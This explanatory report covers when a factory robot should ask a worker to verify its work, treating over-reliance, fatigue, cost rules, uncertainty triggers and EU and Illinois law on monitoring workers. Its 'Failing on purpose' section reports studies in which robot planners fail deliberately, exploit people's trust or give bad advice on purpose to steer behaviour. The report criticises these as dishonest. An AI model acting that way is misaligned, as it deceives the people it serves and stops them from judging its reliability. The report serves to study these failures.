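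The reminders did not bring drivers' eyes back to the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. Glances at the screen rose from 12% before the reminder to 32% during it. The message was on the screen, so drivers had to look away from the road to read it. About 3% of all reminders ended when the driver moved the wheel with a part of the body other than the hands, such as a knee, and 14% when the driver turned a small control on the steering wheel. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that people can learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

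In 52% of the first-stage reminders where the video was clear enough, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. A hand on the wheel does not prove that the driver was watching the road, so some of these reminders may still have been useful. Drivers also learned from the reminders that nudging the wheel was enough to satisfy the sensor.

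The lockout appears to have been a stronger deterrent. Lockouts became rare, but 12 of the 16 involved the same driver, so they are weak evidence about drivers in general. The study had no group without reminders, and every participant was getting used to the car as well as to Autopilot. The videos also did not show drivers' gaze for about a third of first-stage reminders, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

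A companion study of Volvo's Pilot Assist found a similar problem with attention. Throughout the month, one of its three groups was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system, according to IIHS. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, was running its own multiyear study of these safeguards when Mueller and colleagues wrote in 2024.

The exact figures from driving shouldn't be applied to a factory, because the two settings differ. The connector arm can hold a unit in the fixture until the worker has measured it, but a car can't wait for the driver to inspect the road. Drivers were asked to move their hands, while the worker at the station is asked for evidence about a particular joint. A driver alone in a car is also freer to pick up a phone than a worker on a production line.

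The way drivers learned the system's rules is more likely to carry over. In the earlier example, the detector responded when the worker had not used the gauge for 40 units. A worker who discovered this could measure one joint every 39 units and never receive a request. If a request did appear, they could measure the easier latch twice. The station could guard against the first trick by making some requests at random, and against the second by having the gauge identify which latch it is touching.

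### When silence seems to mean safety

The drivers looked elsewhere between reminders. Similarly, a worker could assume that the joint is sound when no request appears. How wrong this assumption is depends on what triggers the requests.

Suppose the station makes 400 units with glossy connectors in a shift, the arm misjudges 40 of them, and the worker's behavior triggers 91 requests for checks. Because the trigger depends only on the worker's behavior and not on the joints, the checks will cover about nine of the bad joints on average. The other 31 will be among the 309 units without a request. One in ten of those units is bad, the same rate as in the whole batch, so the absence of a request is no evidence that a joint is good.

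The requests could do harm if they replace checks that the worker would have made anyway. A worker who was measuring one unit in four unprompted would have caught about ten bad joints, but will catch nine if they now wait for a request.

If the trigger also used the arm's own uncertainty estimates, the absence of a request would be better evidence that a joint was sound, but still not enough to rely on. Suppose the trigger requested checks for 70% of the bad joints and 10% of the sound ones. It would make 64 requests, covering 28 bad joints. The other 12 bad joints would be among the 336 units without a request, a rate of 3.6%. This is much lower than the 10% rate across all 400 units, but still 18 times the rate for the old connectors.

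Random requests help here too, because they sometimes reveal a bad joint in a unit that would otherwise have passed without a request. The station could also count the checks workers make unprompted and send fewer requests to those who make enough of them. This gives workers a reason to keep checking, provided they actually take the measurements.

### When tiredness triggers more checks

A tired worker checks less carefully, which a detector can easily mistake for over-reliance. If the station responds with more requests, the worker becomes more tired and gives it more reason to ask. Suppose the station would make b requests an hour to a fresh worker, and each request tires the worker enough to cause k extra requests in the next hour:

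requests next hour = b + k × requests this hour

With b = 10 and k = 0.5, the hourly number of requested checks rises from 10 to 15, then to 17.5, and eventually settles at b ÷ (1 − k) = 20. Tiredness doubles the number of requests, but the process stays under control. With k = 1.2, the number goes from 10 to 22, 36 and 54, and in the fifth hour requests would outnumber the units the station makes. Whenever k is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until something stops it. No published experiment appears to have measured k for people working with a physical robot, so a factory would have to watch its own hourly number for a rise.

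More checks can also catch fewer faults. Suppose a check by eye catches 90% of faults when the worker is fresh, and this average falls by 0.2 percentage points for every check in the shift. With 40 bad joints among 400 units, the results would be:

| Checks per shift | Share of faults that each check catches, on average | Bad joints caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 4 |
| 100 | 70% | 7 |
| 200 | 50% | 10 |
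| 300 | 30% | 9 |
| 400 | 10% | 4 |

On these invented figures, inspecting every unit catches no more bad joints than inspecting 50. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows the same pattern for people who approve software agents' actions. Safety was greatest when the system referred only some actions to a person, because more requests made the reviewer less reliable. The best number of inspections for a factory would depend on the task.

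A cap is the simplest way to break the loop. A cap of 20 requests an hour keeps the number at 20 even when k is 1.2. But faults would get through if the arm carried on as normal after the station reached the cap, so doubtful units should then go to the tray for unchecked units, for someone else to measure.

A rest break reduces tiredness and helps identify why checks have become hasty. If the worker's checks become careful again after the break, tiredness was probably the problem. If they are just as hasty, habit or over-reliance is more likely, and the station should change the request or show the worker some recent faults. Planted faults can show whether the checks have improved. Mitchell and colleagues propose that an organisation could respond to a missed planted error with a break, a change of task or retraining, none of which adds to the number of checks.

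Breaks can be short. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock-like device and responded to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer signals and reacted more slowly over time. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. On the same schedule, a worker at the station would lose about a tenth of their time, more than most of the checking schemes considered earlier would take. But the connector worker already fits cables between inspections, so they would probably need fewer breaks than someone who only watches.

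A change of task can serve the same purpose without stopping the line. For example, two workers could swap stations every hour, which would also prevent either from having a long run of approvals. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation for code reviewers for that reason. The new task has to make different demands, because someone who moves from inspecting connectors to inspecting circuit boards gets little rest.

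Mitchell and colleagues describe another feedback loop, in which developers train an AI system on its users' approvals. Tired people approve more, and the system learns to produce whatever they approve. The same could happen if engineers retrained the arm's camera on the worker's confirmations, because every bad joint the worker confirmed out of habit would train it to classify similar joints as sound. Readings from the gauge would be much safer training data.

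### When checks keep people alert

Having too little to do can also reduce attention. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists both under-stimulating tasks and sustained high workloads among the causes of the vigilance decrement. A verification request might therefore help a bored worker even if it would exhaust a busy one, much as a period of manual work helped people monitor the simulated engines.

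The experiment by Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues supports this only in part. People stayed alert when half of the relevant dots needed a response, but on the old connectors only about one check in 500 would reveal a misjudged joint. Being active may be enough to relieve boredom, or people may also need to find something now and then. The 30-second interruptions gave people a change without adding any targets, which suggests that activity alone can help.

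Checks may help workers stay alert only when there are faults to find. A factory could test this by giving workers the same number of checks with and without planted faults, then comparing how many other faults they notice between checks. If so, adding more checks on a reliable line will tire workers without making them more alert.

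## Deciding when a check is worth its cost

A check is worth requesting if, on average, it prevents more loss than it costs. Five quantities decide this:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Probability that the robot's action or result is wrong |
| L | Loss if the error gets through |
| d₀ | Probability that the worker catches an error without a request |
| d₁ | Probability that the worker catches an error after a request |
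| c | Cost of the check |

Without a request, the expected loss is p × L × (1 − d₀). With one, it is p × L × (1 − d₁), plus the cost of the check. Subtracting the second from the first gives the rule:

request a check if p × L × (d₁ − d₀) > c

Suppose the arm's camera has drifted slightly out of adjustment, so the arm passes a bad joint on 2% of units. Each bad joint that gets through costs €200. A check delays the station by 18 seconds, which costs €0.30 at €1 a minute.

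| Worker | Errors caught without a request | Errors caught after a request | Benefit of the request | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 85% | 0.02 × €200 × 0.05 = €0.20 | −€0.10 |
| Over-reliant | 30% | 85% | 0.02 × €200 × 0.55 = €2.20 | +€1.90 |

The arm is equally unreliable in both rows, but the request is worth making only for the over-reliant worker, because the attentive one would have caught most of the errors anyway.

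A worker who notices 85% of bad joints when they look, but looks at only 35% of units, catches about 30% of bad joints. A request helps by making them look at the rest. It doesn't help a worker who looks at every joint but fails to notice the faults, as many people did in the life-support simulations. For that worker d₀ and d₁ are equal, and the station needs a better check, such as the gauge.

Under the rule, a request is worthwhile if the arm's error rate exceeds 0.27% for the over-reliant worker or 3% for the attentive one. Detecting over-reliance therefore changes the decision only between these limits, when the arm has become somewhat worse but not bad enough to justify interrupting everyone. It doesn't change the decision for the old connectors, whose 0.2% error rate is below both limits, or for the glossy ones, whose 10% rate is above both.

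A factory will rarely know these quantities exactly, but rough estimates may be enough. At a 2% error rate, requesting a check from the over-reliant worker saves money if a missed fault costs more than about €27. For the attentive worker, the fault would have to cost more than €300. The detection rates are harder to estimate, and the factory would need planted faults or a second inspection to measure them.

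### False rejections and rising costs

A worker who looks harder for faults may also reject more sound joints. If a request makes them reject an extra share f of sound joints, and each needless rejection costs R, the rule becomes:

request a check if p × L × (d₁ − d₀) > c + (1 − p) × R × f

With R at €20 and f at 5%, false rejections add €0.98 to the cost of each request, more than three times the cost of the worker's time. The net benefit for the over-reliant worker falls from €1.90 to €0.92. If f is 10%, the request is not worth making even for that worker. A gauge keeps f low, which can matter more than making the check quick.

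Requests can also become more burdensome as they accumulate. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) designed a robot to account for this when picking up food for people who cannot feed themselves. They asked 106 people, 14 of them with mobility limitations, to rate their workload as a simulated robot interrupted them with questions every minute or two. They used these ratings to train a model that predicts workload from the robot's recent questions. The robot asks how to pick up a piece of food only if its uncertainty about the best method outweighs the predicted workload.

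In a test with a physical robot and 19 people, this method achieved 26% higher success than a robot that never asked, and workload rose 47% less than with one that always asked. The robot mostly asked about banana slices, which are soft and hard to pick up, and handled carrot and melon by itself. The results depend heavily on how workload is estimated. In simulation, the robot asked about 87% of foods when Banerjee and colleagues used a workload model trained on people without mobility limitations. With a model trained on people with mobility limitations and on therapists simulating those limitations, it asked about 33%, and its average success score halved.

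For the connector station, suppose a check costs €0.30 plus €0.05 for every other check in the past hour. If the station applies the rule to one unit at a time, it will keep interrupting the over-reliant worker until there have been 38 checks in an hour. By then each check costs €2.20, the same amount it saves, so the checks bring no net benefit.

The mistake is to ignore that each check makes the following ones more expensive. At a steady n checks an hour, the net benefit per hour is:

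n × (€2.20 − €0.30 − €0.05n)

The station gains the most, about €18 an hour, at 19 checks an hour. The best number of checks is therefore half the number at which a single check no longer saves more than it costs.

### Five policies on the same numbers

Suppose the worker is over-reliant for 120 of the 400 units in a shift and attentive for the other 280. The arm makes eight errors, spread evenly, and the detection rates are the same as before. The station could follow any of these five policies:

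| Policy | Requests | Loss from missed errors | Total cost if each check costs €0.30 | Total cost if checks become more expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | €560 | €560 | €560 |
| Always ask | 400 | €240 | €360 | €1,560 |
| Ask at random | 120 | €464 | €500 | €608 |
| Ask when the arm is uncertain | 120 | €336 | €372 | €480 |
| Ask when the worker seems over-reliant | 120 | €368 | €404 | €512 |

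The uncertainty trigger selects 120 units that contain 70% of the errors. The over-reliance trigger catches 84 of the 120 over-reliant moments, and its other 36 requests are wasted on an attentive worker. The last column uses the rising cost above and assumes that requests are spread evenly over the shift. The table leaves out false rejections.

Always asking for verification costs the least of the five policies if every check costs the same, but by far the most if the cost per check rises as checks accumulate. In the second case, asking at random also costs more than never asking. A factory therefore needs to know how quickly its workers tire before it can choose a policy.

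The uncertainty trigger does slightly better than the over-reliance trigger here only because of the accuracy assumed for it. If a new coating makes the camera's confidence scores the same for bad joints as for good ones, the uncertainty trigger becomes no better than requesting checks at random. The over-reliance trigger's results stay the same because it does not depend on the camera.

The station could also combine the two signals. If they err independently, asking for a check when either signal appears would lead to 204 requests and a total cost of €340, at a constant €0.30 per check. Asking only when both appear would lead to 36 requests and a total cost of €446, with rising costs per check. Each total is lower than that of any of the five policies in the same column. Waiting for both signals makes more sense the more the requests tire people.

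### When the robot should hand over instead

If a robot has good evidence that it is unreliable, it seems wrong for it to carry on and test whether the worker is paying attention. It could instead stop or leave the task to the person, though whether this is better depends on the alternative.

Suppose seating a connector by hand takes the worker an extra minute, which costs €1, and leaves 0.5% of joints bad, an expected loss of another €1. The total is €2 per unit. Letting the arm work and requesting a check by eye costs €0.30 plus the expected loss from the 15% of errors that the worker still misses:

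| Arm's error rate | Arm works, worker checks by eye | Worker does the step by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | €0.90 | €2.00 |
| 5.7% | €2.00 | €2.00 |
| 10% | €3.30 | €2.00 |

The objection is therefore right about the glossy batch if the joints can only be checked by eye. With a gauge that catches 99% of bad joints, a request costs €0.50 per unit at the same error rate, and the arm can keep working. These figures exclude the cost of repairing the faults a check catches. If the error could injure someone, the arm should stop, because money is a poor measure of the loss and the worker might notice too late.

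A trigger based on over-reliance is still useful in two situations. One is a moderate error rate, such as the drifting camera's 2%, where handing every unit to the worker would waste their time but leaving the arm unchecked is expensive. The other is a robot that gives no sign that it is failing. It cannot hand over at the right moment, so a check prompted by the worker's behaviour may be how the factory discovers the problem.

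### Robots that ask when they are uncertain

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) tested how well robots' uncertainty can guide requests for help. In their simulator, a robot arm has just failed at a task and must choose a repair. It can act on its own diagnosis of the failure or ask a person first. The penalty is 1 unit for the right repair, 11 in total for choosing the wrong one, and 3 for asking a question. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%.

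If q is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

cost of acting = 1 × q + 11 × (1 − q) = 11 − 10q

cost of asking = 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10q) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5q

Asking and acting cost the same when q, the probability that the robot is right, is about 0.588. Below that threshold the robot should ask. At q = 0.4, for example, asking costs 5.4 and acting costs 7. At q = 0.8 the robot should act, because acting costs 3 and asking costs 4.8. If a question costs 6, the threshold falls to 0.24, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask.

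Pathak and Krishna then gave the choice to six open AI models that interpret images and text. When the arm had dropped an object, no model diagnosed the cause from camera images more accurately than always guessing the most common cause, which is right 40% of the time. The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. One model reported 50 out of 100 for every dropped object, and another reported 100. No model's rate of asking tracked the price of a question. A person's answer still raised final accuracy to between 70% and 81% for the four models with enough data.

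The robot's own sensors often had the information the camera lacked. A simple classifier using force measurements identified the cause of a dropped object 98.6% of the time. When the researchers passed a text summary of those measurements to the models, four of the six beat the 40% baseline. At the connector station, a sensor that recorded the force needed to press in each connector might resolve many doubtful cases without interrupting anyone.

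The value of a question also depended on how the person phrased the answer. When the scripted person described the problem in everyday words instead of naming one of the listed causes, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another, while two others stayed about the same. This is another reason for the station to request a gauge reading rather than a comment. These results come from a simulator and fairly small models, so a stronger model might diagnose failures better. A factory should still measure how often the robot is right instead of relying on the confidence it reports.

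*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) offers a way to correct unreliable confidence. Its method generates several possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and uses an AI model to assess which outcomes fit the instruction, with "none of the above" always an option. The researchers first run the system on examples with known answers, then use its mistakes to decide how unlikely an option must be before the robot can rule it out, a technique called conformal prediction.

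If only one action is left, the robot carries it out. If there are several, it asks the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to take over, and later learns from the correction. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 5%, and the method guarantees the right response in the other 95% of situations. In simulated and physical tests, the method did 30% better on ambiguous instructions than methods without this correction.

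The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples used for calibration. Glossy connectors would not meet this condition if every example had the old coating. An error limit also doesn't take costs into account. A 5% error rate may be acceptable if each error costs €1 but far too high if it costs €200.

*INSIGHT* (2025) instead triggers requests by tracking how uncertain a robot's control model is as it generates each small part of a movement. A second model learns from past runs which patterns of uncertainty mean the robot needs help. Detailed labels showing when help was needed gave the most reliable triggers, although rougher labels were a practical alternative. A factory would have to produce such labels for its own robot, because uncertainty during a movement does not always lead to a fault.

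### When ignored requests lead to fewer requests

Better estimates of a machine's reliability can reduce missed errors. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had people help two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. One estimated its confidence with a separate network trained to recognise its mistakes, and the other used its ordinary probability scores. Each signalled for help when its confidence was below a threshold. In the first round, which had eight participants, people missed an average of 2.4 errors in 50 images with the classifier that had the separate network, compared with 4.8 with the other. They also took over unnecessarily less often (4.1 times against 9.4), and the team's accuracy was 95% instead of 90%.

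The threshold began at 50% and moved five points at a time. It fell when the person ignored a request, which made requests less frequent, and rose when the person stepped in without a request. This suits someone who ignores requests because they can see that the classifier is right, but someone who ignores them out of over-reliance needs more requests. Ten ignored requests in a row would bring the threshold from 50% to zero, and the requests would stop.

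A robot that adapts to a person's willingness to help can have the same problem. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes MICoBot, a system that divides household tasks between a robot and a person. In one session, a person refused two requests, and MICoBot's estimate of the chance that they would help next time fell to 5%. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%.

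When a robot is asking for a favour, it is reasonable for it to ask less often after a refusal. A verification request protects the product, so the check should still happen after someone refuses. The station could explain the reason more clearly or send the unit to the tray for someone else to measure.

### Predicting whether a cue will help

The rule needs an estimate of how much a request will change what the worker does. Fukuchi and Yamada's cue system, Pred-RC (short for Predictive Reliance Calibrator), makes a similar estimate when it predicts how likely a person is to rely on an AI with and without a cue, which shows the AI's confidence. If s is the AI's probability of success, r₁ is the predicted reliance with the cue and r₀ is the predicted reliance without it, then Pred-RC follows this rule:

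show the cue if |r₀ − s| − |r₁ − s| > threshold

(The paper prints the inequality the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation.) A higher threshold means fewer cues.

Fukuchi and Yamada give an example from their character-reading task. The AI had an 85.4% chance of reading an image correctly. The network predicted a 65.7% chance that the participant would leave the image to the AI if they saw the cue, and a 34.9% chance if they did not. Showing the cue would narrow the gap between the AI's chance of being correct and the participant's chance of relying on it from 50.5 points to 19.7, so the program showed it. The participant correctly chose the AI.

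One task earlier, the same participant had received no cue. They had just seen the AI fail three times in a row and had started doing the work by hand. Yet the network predicted about 96% reliance with or without a cue. The participant did the task by hand again, although the AI would have got it right. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the network gave too much weight to the image's blue background, which usually made people choose the AI, and too little to the recent failures.

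People noticed such patterns too. The AI read one kind of image correctly 90% of the time, another 60% of the time, and two others never. Of the 45 participants who commented, 21 said they used features such as the blue background to decide. Once they had learned which images the AI could read, they probably needed fewer cues. Pred-RC might prevent fewer interruptions at a station where good and bad joints look alike.

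To use the method for verification requests, a factory could train the network to predict whether the worker will catch a fault with and without a request. The station could then use these predictions, d₁ and d₀, directly in the cost rule. Training data would be hard to collect because real faults are rare, so the network would have to learn mainly from planted ones.

### Planning with trust as a hidden state

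Pred-RC considers one task at a time. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner that also considers how the robot's next action will affect the person's later behaviour. The planner is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7.

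The task is to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team scores points as follows:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner keeps a probability for each level of trust. It updates these according to whether the person steps in and whether the robot succeeds, then chooses the object that promises the highest total score over the whole task. It uses two models that the researchers fitted to data from 222 online participants. One describes how trust changes after each outcome. The other gives the probability that the person will let the robot continue:

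P(let it continue) = S(b × score for success + (1 − b) × score for failure)

Here b is the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success, which rises with trust, and S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). When the robot reaches for the glass, the person lets it continue about 5% of the time if b is 50%, 50% of the time if b is 75%, and 86% of the time if b is 90%. Including trust improved the model's fit only slightly (a log-likelihood of −153.4, compared with −156.4 without trust), even though the version with trust had more parameters to adjust.

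Chen and colleagues compared the planner with a robot that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first. The planner's robot began with the bottles, where failure carried no penalty, and left the glass until last. Among 201 online participants, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With a physical arm and 20 participants, the reductions were 100% and 71%. Team scores were significantly higher with the planner in both experiments.

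The robot never failed in these experiments, so they tested a remedy for too little trust. They also do not show that the robot needs to track trust, because the researchers did not compare it with a robot that always took the bottles first, without estimating anything. Such a robot might have done just as well.

### Failing on purpose

To address too much trust, Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that dropped the glass in 90% of its attempts. They reduced the score for moving a bottle to 0.3 and let the robot fail deliberately with any object. The planner had the robot reach for the can first to test whether the person would intervene. If the person did not, which indicated high trust, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles. By the time it reached for the glass, the person was likely to intervene.

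Over 10,000 simulated runs, this strategy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one designed to maximise trust. The difference is statistically reliable only within the simulation, since nobody tested deliberate failure on participants.

The comparison also leaves out a much better option, in which a robot that is reliable with the other objects clears them and leaves the glass to the person. This plan could not score below zero, because every success earns points and the person loses none by moving an object. It was not available to the planner because the model required the robot to reach for every object itself. Chen and colleagues point out that their arm could not speak, but they could use a light or a printed label to warn people that it drops glasses.

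A deliberate failure can lower trust sharply, but the effect might not last. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot made a successful delivery, then fell to 57.0 after a scripted failure. But Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, found that later successes restored people's view of a robot. Their participants watched videos of a robot moving objects, then bet money either on its next attempt or on a coin toss. An arm that usually works well would have to fail repeatedly to offset the effect of its successes.

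A more serious objection is that deliberate failures are dishonest. A robot that drops a bottle on purpose misleads the person about how well it can handle bottles. If they find out, they can no longer tell which of its failures are real, so they can't use its behaviour to decide when to check. The factory could plant faults more honestly by telling workers in advance that it does this and revealing each fault afterwards. Workers would then get accurate evidence of how many faults they catch.

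A planner can produce deceptive behaviour even when no one has programmed it to deceive. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, give the example of a robot and a person setting a table, where each would prefer the other to carry the plates. If the robot carries all it can, the table gets four plates, the robot scores 2.4 and the person scores 4. If the robot instead plans on the person taking its behaviour at face value, it brings only one plate, and the person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two. The robot's score rises to 2.8, but the person's falls to 2 and the table has only three plates. Losey and Sadigh suggest that such influence could help get people to take part when they depend too much on a robot's help, though in this example it benefits the robot at the person's expense.

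*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) reports simulations in which a robot's manipulation also depended on what it assumed about people. The robot advised a person whether to wear protective gear at a series of sites. It deliberately gave bad advice once trust was low if it assumed that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it recommended, but gave honest advice if it assumed that the person would ignore it. Rewarding the robot for gaining trust stopped most of the manipulation, but not at the last site, where trust had no further use. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) refines this reward so that a designer can limit how much task performance the robot gives up for trust.

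An over-reliant worker already trusts the arm too much, so rewarding higher trust is the wrong correction. A reward for accurate trust would fit better, but the robot would still be choosing what to let the worker believe. It is simpler to exclude deliberate failure and false information from the planner's possible actions. The station can lower excessive trust honestly by showing the worker the arm's real mistakes.

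### Setting limits on requests

A station does not need a planner to apply most of this. Four controls would cover the drifting camera:

| Control | Possible setting |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Request a check only if its expected benefit exceeds €0.30 plus €0.10 for each check in the past hour |
| Cooling-off period | After a request prompted by over-reliance, wait five units before making another for the same reason |
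| Budget | At most 19 requests an hour, of which up to 12 respond to over-reliance |
| Release | Stop when the worker has measured five of the last 20 units unprompted, or when someone has repaired and tested the camera |

The threshold uses €0.10 per recent check instead of €0.05 because each request also makes later ones more expensive. If the cost estimates are right, the threshold alone limits requests to 19 an hour. The budget protects the worker from errors in those estimates.

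The cooling-off period gives the worker time to change their behaviour before the station treats the first request as failed. One request every five minutes makes 12 an hour, which leaves seven for units where the arm is uncertain and for random checks. The cooling-off period should not apply to those units, because a doubtful joint needs a check however recently the worker made the last one.

The conditions for starting and stopping requests should also differ. If requests began after 40 units without a measurement and ended as soon as the worker measured one, they would stop after every check and could begin again 40 units later. Requests should instead continue until the worker has measured five units out of 20 without being asked, which is better evidence that the worker's habit has changed.

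A run of sound joints is weak evidence that the camera is working again. The station would need about 1,100 checks in a row without a fault, or nearly three shifts of checking every unit, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.27%, the point below which requests aren't worthwhile even for an over-reliant worker. Someone could test the camera much faster by showing it a tray of joints known to be bad. If requests are continuing at the end of the shift, a supervisor should have the camera repaired or make inspection a regular step with its own time in the schedule.

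## Worker monitoring and responsibility for approved actions

To apply these limits, the station has to record when each worker last used the gauge, how they answered each request and which units they approved. A supervisor could use the same record to judge how hard someone works or to decide whom to blame for a bad joint. European law regulates this monitoring in some detail but offers much less guidance on who is to blame.

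### What the employer may collect

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies to both a log of gauge readings and a video of someone's eyes. The employer needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, must collect no more than that purpose requires, and must tell workers what it collects. Heart activity can reveal health information, which is subject to stricter rules.

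These rules favour collecting data about the work rather than about individual workers. The station can trigger a request using only a count showing that nobody has measured the last 40 joints. It doesn't need a name or a video, and it can delete the count at the end of the shift. Giving workers individual feedback on the faults they miss requires names, so the employer would have to justify that use separately.

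### Whether a trust score infers an emotion

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

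The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace covers only inferences from biometric data, according to the European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Biometric data here includes eye tracking, body movements and heartbeats, whereas the GDPR limits the term to data that can identify someone. Factories count as workplaces. It remains unclear whether trust or attention counts as an emotion.

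On one reading, neither is. The act's examples of emotions include happiness, anger and satisfaction, and it excludes physical states such as fatigue. A system may also detect a visible movement as long as it does not infer an emotion from that movement. For example, the European Commission accepts exam software that tracks where students look. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it also accepts a car system that uses gaze and posture to detect that a driver has lost focus.

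The opposite reading relies on the Commission's view that "emotion" should be read broadly and that nobody should avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. Researchers often define trust as an attitude. The Commission also gives inferring students' interest and attention, and measuring employees' boredom, as examples of banned uses.

None of these examples resolves the question. The driver loses focus because of a physical state, such as drowsiness, sleep or sudden illness, whereas a worker who ignores the arm may be wide awake. The example about students' attention involves a system that already recognises emotions, so it does not show that attention is itself an emotion.

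The first reading is convincing for a system that only records where a worker looks. It is weaker for one that turns gaze, movement or heart activity into a trust score, because the score describes a state of mind. The likely results for the connector station are:

| What the station records or estimates | Probable position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Joints since the worker last used the gauge | Outside, because this is not biometric data |
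| Whether the worker looked at the latch | Outside, if the system infers no emotion |
| Whether the worker is tired | Outside, because fatigue is a physical state |
| How much the worker trusts the arm, judging by gaze and movement | Uncertain |
| Whether the worker is bored or anxious, judging by heart activity | Inside, unless the safety exception applies |

The Commission limits the safety exception to protecting life and health, so the factory could use it for a system that slows the arm near an inattentive worker but not for one that looks for badly seated connectors. An employer may measure a lack of concentration where it creates a specific danger, such as around dangerous machines, but may not reuse the data to assess performance.

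The employer would also have to show that no less intrusive method would work. That would be hard at this station, because certified speed limits and protective stops already protect the worker without estimating their state of mind.

### When monitoring counts as high-risk

Monitoring that the ban does not cover may still be "high-risk" under the AI Act, meaning it is lawful but subject to extra duties. This category includes AI systems that monitor or evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. The European Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems that serve only medical or safety purposes or protect company property. They also exclude systems that help workers with their tasks, if those systems alert only the workers themselves and do not press them to produce more.

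A verification request that only the worker sees could qualify for this last exemption. For the glossy batch, however, a supervisor also gets a call when three unchecked units have collected in the tray. The call could reveal that the worker has left requests unanswered, so the system might no longer qualify. A weekly list of each worker's missed faults would be even harder to defend as mere support.

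The high-risk category also includes AI systems that allocate tasks according to individual behaviour. A station that assigns manual work to people who monitor the arm poorly could fall into this category. Having a supervisor confirm each decision would not exempt it, because the Commission says that human involvement does not by itself lower a system's risk class.

The AI Act, however, covers only AI systems. A counter that triggers a request after 40 unmeasured joints is probably not an AI system, because it follows a simple rule that a person wrote. The GDPR would still apply if the factory could link the count to a worker.

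### Consent and workers' views

A signed consent form would be a weak legal basis for monitoring in Europe. Data protection authorities there rarely consider employees' consent valid, because people who fear for their jobs cannot freely refuse. The European Commission points out that employers using emotion recognition at work must also consult workers or their representatives under EU employment law and national procedures. Countries and collective agreements can set stricter rules.

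Illinois gives consent a much larger role. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. An employer may make that release a condition of employment. An employer would probably need a release to use a camera that maps a worker's face to estimate gaze, whatever the system infers from the images. The act does not list heart activity, although European law treats it as more sensitive than gaze.

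Workers may not accept the system even if it is legal. The EU's agency for safety and health at work (EU-OSHA) warns in *Advanced robotics and automation* that collecting data about individuals can make them feel watched. This can cause stress and reduce motivation, job satisfaction and trust in the organisation, even when the employer follows the GDPR. The agency cites a 2020 paper on personalising robots for this point, so the warning is a reason to ask workers about a particular system, but it does not show how many would object.

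According to EU-OSHA, people can feel a loss of control when a robot changes its behaviour without warning. At the connector station, workers should know before the first shift which signals trigger a verification request or slow the arm, and who can see the records. Some might then learn how to avoid requests, but random checks can limit this without keeping the monitoring secret.

### What the law requires of human oversight

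The AI Act's current rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a machine's output.

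Article 14 does not require a system to detect over-reliance or respond to it. The awareness requirement could lead to little more than a warning in a manual. In experiments by Vicente and Matute, general warnings about AI errors had only modest and inconsistent effects. The article requires verification only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

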